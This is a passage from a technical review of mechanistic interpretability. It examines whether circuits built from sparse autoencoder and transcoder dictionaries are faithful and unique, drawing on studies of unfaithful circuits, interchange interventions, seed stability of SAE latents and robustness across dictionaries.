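Changing the *input* gives a different result. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. In the transcoder, $p\cdot x$ drops to 2.9 and the latent's coefficient to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9. The Jacobians, which describe how each output responds to each input, show the same disagreement. For the first three positions at $p$, they are

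$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposed penalising the difference between these matrices during training. Computing the full matrices would take too much compute for a large model, but the difference can be estimated by comparing how the network and the transcoder respond to small random changes in the input. In the toy model, the penalty removed the latent for the repeated point, though some other latents ended up slightly rotated. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks. Superposition spreads a feature over neurons that also represent other features, so part of the network's Jacobian is interference that an explanation should leave out.

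The repeated point changed the mechanism within one layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also change the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer computes

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
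$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 when the first pair differs, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 when the second pair does. The second layer combines these results:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The final value $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four inputs for which $i$ is 1, and wrote both the intermediate values and $i$. By contrast, a single-layer transcoder kept the two steps, with second-layer latents that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

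The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. In the usual design, the penalty depends on the length of the latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$. Four separate latents, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have lengths that add up to 4.

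Intervening between the layers exposes the shortcut. Take $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer changes the network's final value to 0. The lookup circuit wrongly predicts that the value will stay at 1, because the circuit's answer doesn't depend on $e$. A test that only compares outputs on the 16 inputs can't detect this error.

There is some evidence of the same effect in language models. In GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while comparable single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also studied why Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a passage from a standard software licence. In the single-layer circuit, general latents for lists of present-tense verbs worked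 together with latents for words about selling. In the cross-layer circuit, most influence came directly from latents in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text.

Interventions gave some support to the single-layer account. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer circuit, but accepted that this circuit might still correctly describe how the model handles this passage. The intervention shows that these directions can affect the choice of verb form, but not that the model needs them to recall a memorised licence.

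### Many explanations without any dictionary

So far, the tests have failed to detect faults that sparse training introduced. Better dictionaries might not solve the problem, because many explanations can pass even without a dictionary, as Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

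They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and in 85 cases the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when neither input is true, 0.6 when one is and 1.2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.3 counts as "true", and AND if only values above 0.9 do. Later neurons restrict which interpretations are possible, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

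Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They ran both on an input, replaced an intermediate value in each with its value from a different input, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. Of 56 algorithms for XOR, they tried two. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of assigning their variables to its neurons.

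As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. These counts are underestimates because the search left out the largest circuits and any interpretation that spread one gate over several neurons.

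Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for their behaviour, although the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model performs many tasks, which might constrain its explanations in the same way. But it also has vastly more neurons, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* confirms that wider hidden layers lead to more equivalent circuits. In the same experiments, training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

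Larger models show at least part of the same pattern. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes a way to measure it in language models by testing whether two circuits preserve the model's accuracy on a task while sharing few connections. If two such circuits have 100 connections each and 20 in common, their overlap is 20 out of 180 distinct connections, or 0.11. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that small changes in the inputs lead the search to circuits that look different but can replace one another. Those circuits consist of the model's own components, and the paper leaves open whether circuits made of dictionary latents behave the same way.

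Interchangeable circuits may be different samples from one redundant mechanism rather than competing explanations. But some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR involve different intermediate steps, and their tests could not distinguish between them.

### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention requires a map from each of the algorithm's variables to the part of the activation that holds it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, passing the test is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

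Their maps turn an activation $h$ into a new list of the same length, $\phi(h)$, in a way that one can reverse. The researcher assigns some entries of the new list to a variable, swaps those entries with values from another input, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map gives a perfect score. The theorem covers swaps that use values real inputs can produce, and it has further assumptions:

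- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can list all finite texts.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, this is possible because each input has its own activation, so the map can distinguish every input. A swap combines entries from two inputs into a list that neither would have produced. The reversed map can turn this list into any activation the researcher needs, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then acts as a lookup table, and the network only reads out the result.

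Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the IOI task, they tested an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models with perfect accuracy at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task even when fully trained, but their activations could also be closely aligned with the algorithm. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

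Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activation, gave more sensible results. Their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability but sometimes exceeded its accuracy, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but the map may be impossible to find from limited data and may fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. On a different task, even their complex maps scored only about 50% for one of the algorithms, probably because the maps were still too small. So the practical danger is that a flexible map memorises its training examples.

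Circuits built from dictionaries are less prone to this problem because changing a latent's coefficient moves the activation along a fixed direction, which can't encode an elaborate lookup table. But the researcher still chooses from thousands of latents in many possible dictionaries, and having more options makes it more likely that they will find a circuit that passes the test by chance.

### Harder tests

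These failures came from particular, often lenient, tests. Unusual inputs can make a test harder, because two mechanisms that behave the same on familiar data may differ elsewhere, as the absolute-value transcoder did when one number changed. Circuits often fail such tests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 on one version of the task and tested them on others. With one search method, a circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. But a score of 0.07 means the circuit explained little even on the sentences used to find it.

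Unusual inputs don't always help. In the Boolean example, one can replace the network's two steps with a sum of four one-step terms:

$$i=\sum_{\pm,\pm}\text{ReLU}\bigl(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\bigr)$$

The sum covers all four combinations of signs. This formula agrees with the two-step network on the 16 training inputs and on every other input between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two differ only outside that range. For example, with $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=0$, the network's final value is 1 and the formula's is 0. A single intervention on $e$ would reveal a difference between them that testing inputs between −1 and 1 would not.

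Checking a circuit's predictions on new inputs is a reasonable test of a predictive claim, but a mechanistic claim also needs interventions on the intermediate steps. In an online discussion of the Boolean model, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods can give the same output for every input and still work differently.

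Another option is to intervene on several units at once. If a network has two ways of doing a task, ablating either one may have no visible effect, while ablating both stops the network from doing the task. A completeness test removes the whole circuit and checks whether the rest of the network can still do the task. Méloux and colleagues required their 85 circuits only to compute XOR, so some of them might have failed a completeness test. More than one might still have passed, because two different circuits can share a neuron that the task requires.

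Joint interventions are also more demanding because their effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects. In Li's graphs, the prediction error was much larger for removing sixteen latents than for removing one. But researchers can't test every combination, since the 86 nodes in the verb-agreement circuit have $2^{86}$ subsets, or about $8\times10^{25}$. A circuit that passes on a random sample of these could still fail on an important combination that wasn't tested.

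Limiting the allowed maps addresses the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, but people disagree about where to set the limits. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They had no principled way to balance the two. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider them too restrictive. The paper reported no known non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations.

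Requiring the map to be linear isn't enough to prevent spurious findings. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and confirms experimentally that some linear maps do this. The dormant direction $v$ illustrates how this can happen. With a more flexible map, the paper also found a spurious route by which a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

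According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an algorithm and a network can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement revealing where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition requires the map to assign each variable its own separate part of the network. This rules out maps that spread a variable's value across everything else, but when Méloux and colleagues tested separate groups of neurons for XOR, they still found 159 assignments rather than one.

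### What survives a causal test

A causal test can refute a circuit. If a circuit includes an edge between two units, but changing the first has no effect on the second, the edge is wrong. The lookup-table account of the Boolean network fails when someone changes an intermediate value, and the latent for the repeated data point fails when someone changes one input. These failures are grounds for preferring some dictionaries to others, so premise 4 is too strong if it means that researchers have no such grounds. Interventions on inputs and intermediate values are the most useful here, because ablating a latent's output may test only what later layers do with it.

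Choosing between the remaining circuits is harder. Sometimes they predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, so a further experiment could decide between them. In other cases, they divide the same change into different units. For coloured shapes, removing one "red square" latent changes the activation in exactly the same way as removing "red" and "square" together. If two circuits predict the same effect for every possible change to the activations, no causal test can separate them, because such tests work only by changing activations.

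Researchers could then prefer the simpler circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would settle which explanation is right, because rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node seems arbitrary, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They suggest that people who want only prediction and control may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to remove gender bias from a classifier can give that answer, but someone who claims to have found the one sequence of steps the network takes can't.

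## Do independently trained dictionaries share a core of latents?

Several circuits may pass causal testing, and agreement between dictionary training runs might narrow the choice. The reply to premise 1 is that the latents found in nearly every run belong to the network and account for most of its computation, so researchers could build circuits from those latents alone.

This reply succeeds only if the recurring latents account for most of what the network does with its activations. Latents that match across runs must also affect the network in the same way. And the runs must agree because of something in the network, not just because the dictionaries were trained the same way.

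### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The team then took one SAE and looked for a match for each of its latents in the other 95, counting any decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of runs with a match is the latent's reappearance rate:

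$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i,\,d_j^{(r)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr]$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $d_j^{(r)}$ are the directions in run $r$, and the bracket equals 1 if that run has a match and 0 if it doesn't. A latent with matches in 57 of the 95 runs has a rate of 0.6.

The rates peak near both ends of the scale. About 52% of latents are stable, meaning they have a match in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% are unstable, with a match in at most 5%, and the other 38% fall in between. On average, two of these dictionaries share about three-quarters of their latents, far more than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a much larger model.

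The size of the stable group depends on the type of SAE and on how many latents it allows to be active:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
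| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With TopK, more active latents give a better reconstruction and a smaller stable group. ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents but reconstruct noticeably worse. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a larger stable group. Still, the size of the stable group depends partly on the activation function and sparsity, which the researcher chooses.

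In the main TopK setting, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens. Earlier experiments were too short to show whether longer training would eliminate disagreement between seeds, but this result suggests that some would remain.

### How much of the work do stable latents do?

Stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing equal numbers of each would make the stable ones look more important simply because they are active more often. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore compared zeroing the coefficients of *N* randomly chosen stable latents with zeroing those of 4*N* unstable ones. Going by the averages, the unstable group is active about 1.6 times as often in total, so the comparison doesn't favour the stable group on frequency. Zeroing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained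 variance, while zeroing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the resulting reconstructions replaced the original activations.

Part of the explanation is probably that training minimises squared error, which strongly favours learning the directions that account for a lot of the variance in every run. Which low-variance directions a run learns depends more on chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give low-variance directions more weight, the share of unstable latents fell, but the reconstruction became much worse.

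Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Typical unstable latents respond to pieces of spelling, such as "cran" anywhere in a word or "Whit" or "Wal" at the start of one. Typical stable latents respond to reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", or expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Among latents whose automatically written descriptions predicted their activity fairly well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Given only the descriptions of 100 latents, half from each group, GPT-5 put 88 in the right group.

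These results are averages over ordinary text, so they may understate how much unstable latents matter. Paulo and Belrose's latent for Supreme Court citations had a clear meaning and no counterpart in the other run. A latent like that is active so rarely that masking it would hardly change the average prediction, yet it might be central to a circuit for completing legal citations. Researchers usually build circuits for particular behaviours, and the masking test doesn't measure how much a latent matters to each one.

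Before any pruning, a circuit made only of stable latents would also leave out about four in ten of the latents active on a typical token of ordinary text. Multiplying the size of each group by its average frequency gives about 38 stable and 3 unstable latents among the 64 active on such a token. The remaining 23 or so come from the middle group, which the masking test didn't cover.

### Building a dictionary from the core

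Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs its less stable latents by building one without them. They pooled the decoder directions from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training on about two million tokens, an SAE built from these directions explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the directions that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and got the same brief training.

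The pooled dictionary was much more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE, with little loss of quality. On standard tests of SAE quality, it scored slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other two. For example, descriptions of its latents predicted when they were active with a mean score of 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the TopK SAE.

Some of the pooled latents became less stable again during the extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction and aren't just accidents. The method also needs several full training runs, so it doesn't show that a single run could reach the same stability without drawbacks.

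Pooling makes the result less dependent on any one seed but no less dependent on the training setup, because the pooled runs all used the same number of latents, the same *k* and the same data in the same order. The stable directions are those that recur across seeds under that setup.

### The region where unstable latents lie

Unstable latents might share something across runs even if none recurs individually. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable groups, which is roughly the number of dimensions each group's directions substantially use. It was 59–65% of the available dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable group also closely fitted the unstable groups of other runs. Different runs therefore seem to divide up the same region in different ways.

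They tested this idea on synthetic data with known directions. In a 32-dimensional space, they scattered 80 directions freely and confined 20 more to a single plane, then made each data point by adding eight directions together. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself reasonably well. The theory of unique dictionaries would predict this, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 break the spark condition.

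The experiment shows that such crowding is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. If it takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, knowing the region rules out some directions but is far from enough to determine individual latents.

### When are two latents the same?

So far, a match has meant that two latents have close decoder directions. But two latents with the same direction can be active on different inputs, because each latent also has a rule that sets its coefficient. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' directions doesn't constrain the similarity of their coefficients, or vice versa, even when the dictionaries reconstruct the network's activations exactly.

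The proof uses two small examples. In one, every activation is $z\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ varies. Two latents both have direction $g$, but one is active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is above 2. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 1, but they are never active together. In the other example, every activation is $z(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One latent has direction $g_1$ and the other $g_2$. Both have coefficient $z$, so they are always active together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

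To compare the latents' effects on the network, one can ablate each of them and see how similar the resulting changes in the output are. Write $h_j$ and $h_k$ for the two coefficients, and measure how far they are active together, and in proportion, with

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

If the rest of the network responds to small changes through one fixed Jacobian $J$, the similarity of the two effects is

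$$s=\rho\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Since a cosine never exceeds 1, $s$ can't exceed $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the similarity of the effects is at most 0.3, however close the directions are. Real networks respond differently to different inputs, and Suvorikova and colleagues proved a similar bound for that case, which gives more weight to inputs that the network responds to more strongly. Both bounds apply to small changes and may not hold for large enough ablations.

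The formula also shows that two latents with identical coefficients and similar directions can have opposite effects on the output. Suppose their directions are proportional to $u+0.1v$ and $u-0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, which would count as a match under any threshold used so far. If later layers respond only to $v$, removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction to removing the other.

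Such extreme cases may be rare, since Lim and colleagues found that matched latents were mostly active on the same tokens. But a reappearance rate based on directions can't show which matches are exceptions.

Suvorikova and colleagues also measured which latents account for the disagreement between dictionaries. They distributed each latent's energy (its average squared coefficient) over latents in the other dictionary with similar activity, then totaled the remaining mismatch. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories, the latents that held the top half of the energy accounted for only 16–29% of this mismatch, while those that held the bottom tenth accounted for 28–40%. This fits the masking results, since most of the strong activity matches comparatively well across seeds.

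Matches can also be partial. In a still smaller story model, one latent responded mostly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method matched 99% of this latent's energy to a single latent in another run, but that accounted for only 55% of the second latent's share of the energy. The second latent therefore covered nearly everything the first did, plus activity that the method matched to other latents.

### Ablating a latent and its match

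Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents by their effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a set of activations, mostly one per patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each and paired every one with its match in each of the other four runs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

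For each pair, Li ablated the first latent, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the network's output, $\delta$. Ablating the matched latent instead gave a second change, $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 images that no SAE had trained on, was

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

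| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Passes among close matches | Latents that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 | 368 of 640 |

A pair is a close match here if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. Every pair that passed was a close match, but many close matches failed, including about two in five at layer 6 of DINOv2.

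Pairs are very unlikely to pass by chance, so the passes are real agreement, even in the setting with the lowest share. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions were left at their random starting values, and none of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. The lowest share also doesn't depend much on the cutoff, since doubling the allowed error to 0.5 raised it only to 16%.

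Most of the outcomes can be predicted without running the later layers. What matters is whether the two latents contribute nearly the same vectors to the layer itself, and the error in that match is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' coefficients across the image, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's coefficients divided by that of the first. The 1 is the squared size of the first contribution, $r^2$ is that of the second, and the last term is their overlap. Suppose both cosines are 0.9 and the coefficients are equally large. The error is then

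$$1+1-2\times0.9\times0.9=0.38$$

and the pair fails, although most studies would count it as a good match.

Even with the best ratio $r$, the error is at least $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass at the layer only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the coefficients are exactly proportional. The usual threshold therefore accepts latents that can't replace each other at the layer.

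Li used a cutoff of 0.25 for this layer error to predict the result of the output test. The predictions were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The prediction for one pair was wrong on several separate sets of images. That pair's error was 0.178 at the layer but 0.451 at the output, which is possible because later layers can amplify a small difference.

A latent with no single match might still correspond to several latents in the other dictionary. In the Pythia-70M graphs, weighted sums recovered much more than one-to-one matching did. Li tested whether latents were split in this way by fitting each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the other SAE. The number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852, so splitting explains few of the failures. This test is harder than fitting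 directions alone, because the weighted sum must also reproduce when the latent is active.

Requiring a match in all the other runs reduces the core further, to 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents. These latents usually reconstructed more variance than random sets of the same size, which supports the idea that recurring latents contribute disproportionately to reconstruction. In the third setting, however, the difference was clear in only some of the runs.

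The shares come from SAEs trained on image activations, so they are not estimates for language models. Each SAE was trained on activations from only 4,000 images, and those at DINOv2's layer 6 were hardly sparse, with 552 latents active at once. When Li halved the dictionary from 6,144 latents, the share of pairs that passed at DINOv2's layer 11 rose from 41% to 70%.

### Would the runs agree whatever the network had learned?

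Even if two latents match in direction, activity and effect, they may match because their SAEs share data, architecture and a bias towards sparsity. In the coloured-shapes example, every run that found the best dictionary under the L1 penalty would return a "red square" latent. Its reappearance rate would be 1, and ablating it would have the same effect in each of these runs, even though the next layer reads colour and shape separately.

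Random transformers help test the influence of shared data and architecture. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that latents from random transformers were about as easy to describe as those from trained ones. In one version, the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The gap in description scores between random and trained networks was smallest in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token fresh random noise every time it appeared.

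The consistent link between tokens and their vectors therefore seems enough to produce latents that people can describe. The paper suggests that text may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers may add such structure. Its toy models make both explanations plausible but don't show which is correct.

However, latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the layers were building more abstract representations.

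Those experiments compared how easy the latents are to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether latents from a random network also recur by repeating their seed comparison on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents became unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though many still had descriptions that scored well. Something the network learned must therefore contribute to the agreement between runs on the trained network, because the text, architecture and SAE recipe don't produce that much agreement by themselves.

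This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the network *computes* with the recurring latents. The Apollo researchers' distinction between features of the activations and features of the model applies to a latent found in all 96 runs as much as to one found in a single run.

The runs also used the same data in the same order, and on Pythia-70M, reordering the data reduced the overlap nearly as much as changing the starting weights did. Gerasimov and colleagues found a stable group at every dictionary size they tried, but they compared runs of the same size. A latent that also recurred when the size, sparsity and data changed would be a stronger candidate for the core, because fewer shared choices could explain why it recurs.

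### Blocks of directions as the shared unit

If some latents are unstable because several directions can rotate within a shared space, the space may be a better unit of analysis than any direction in it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea using block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but group directions into small blocks and require only that few blocks be active at once. Every direction in an active block can contribute, with a positive or negative coefficient.

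Suppose the rows of a matrix $D$ are the directions of one block and $z$ is the list of their coefficients. For any rotation $Q$,

$$zD=(zQ^\top)(QD)$$

Rotating a block's directions and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves the block's contribution unchanged. It also preserves the length of $z$, which all three designs in the paper use to select the active blocks. In the earlier example of a concept that forms a circle, two SAEs could each learn four latents but share none, because the latents lie at different angles. Two block-sparse featurizers could also learn different axes, but both sets of axes would span the same plane.

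Fel and colleagues tested the designs on synthetic data made by adding points from curved shapes such as circles, spheres and tori. For each shape, they found the best-matching block and measured how much of the shape's variance it reproduced. The averages ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. In the image network DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. The concepts the blocks recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

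These results show how well blocks fit, not whether different runs learn the same blocks. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained ten featurizers from different seeds on synthetic data with 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. Each data point was the sum of four features, and each featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks. When they compared two of the runs, most blocks in one had a counterpart in the other that was active on nearly the same inputs.

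Some shapes still fitted into a single block in one run but were split in another between two blocks that covered different directions of variation. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so one block was enough to represent any of them. Using exactly as many blocks as there were features didn't prevent the splits. A new rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 on data in which some features tended to occur together.

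Unlike single directions, blocks also require the researcher to choose a size. With three-dimensional blocks, Jerpelea and Ananthram sometimes found up to three unrelated linear features in the same block. When they gave the featurizer blocks of different sizes, none of the training methods they tried matched the features to blocks of the right size.

They also trained featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image network, where most features were spread over several blocks. To see the causal effect of a chosen feature, they had to ablate quite a few blocks together. They reported no comparison between seeds for these networks, so the evidence that blocks recur comes from synthetic data with a known answer. Blocks of two to four dimensions are also far smaller than the region that GPT-2's unstable latents share. They might represent a small group such as the days of the week the same way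 in every run, but it isn't known whether they would divide that larger region consistently.

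## Which conclusions survive a change of dictionary?

Two circuits can differ in most of their latents and still support some of the same conclusions. The reply from robustness is to keep only the conclusions that every equally good dictionary supports. In the coloured-shapes example, dictionaries A and B both support the conclusion that the colour readout is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, but they support different conclusions about whether the network handles colour and shape separately. A researcher who followed this reply would report the first conclusion and leave the second question open.

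How much this weakens premise 2 depends on how many interesting conclusions are left.

### Agreement and independence

The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, observed that every workable model of a population distorts something. He suggested studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways and trusting the results they share, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended this to measurements and experiments, arguing that people have better reason to believe in something if they can detect it in several independent ways.

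Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods fail independently. Suppose each of four methods gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all four give that answer in 0.16% of cases (0.2⁴). If they always fail together, all four give it in 20% of cases, and the last three add no evidence to the first. Wimsatt himself warned of illusory robustness, in which models agree because they share an assumption. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993), in a critique of Levins's paper, argued that if all the models are false, their agreement may reflect something they have in common rather than a fact about the world.

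Dictionaries that differ only in their seed are far from independent, since the sparsity penalty can cause the same error in every run. Changing the size, data or training target removes some of the shared causes of error. Comparing against a method with no sparsity penalty is a better check, because that method's errors must have other causes.

### Four dictionaries for a neutrino detector

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) repeated a whole study with four dictionaries. The network studied, PolarBERT, is a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses each event into an activation of 256 numbers, from which an output module predicts the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained a second module on the same activations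 to predict the size of the first module's error.

The four SAEs each had 1,024 latents and differed only in their seed. Each explained about 99.4% of the variance, so premise 1 holds here.

In each dictionary, the researchers searched for latents with particular roles. A "bright-clean" latent is active on events with a lot of light and few auxiliary pulses, which the detector didn't fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. An "auxiliary" latent is active on dim events made up mostly of such pulses. A latent's score is the probability that it is more active on a random event of the right kind than on a random event of the wrong kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As a control, they recomputed the score on events matched for properties such as the number of pulses, the total light and the neutrino's true direction.

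| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent, lowest score under controls | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Passed all controls | yes | no | yes | yes |
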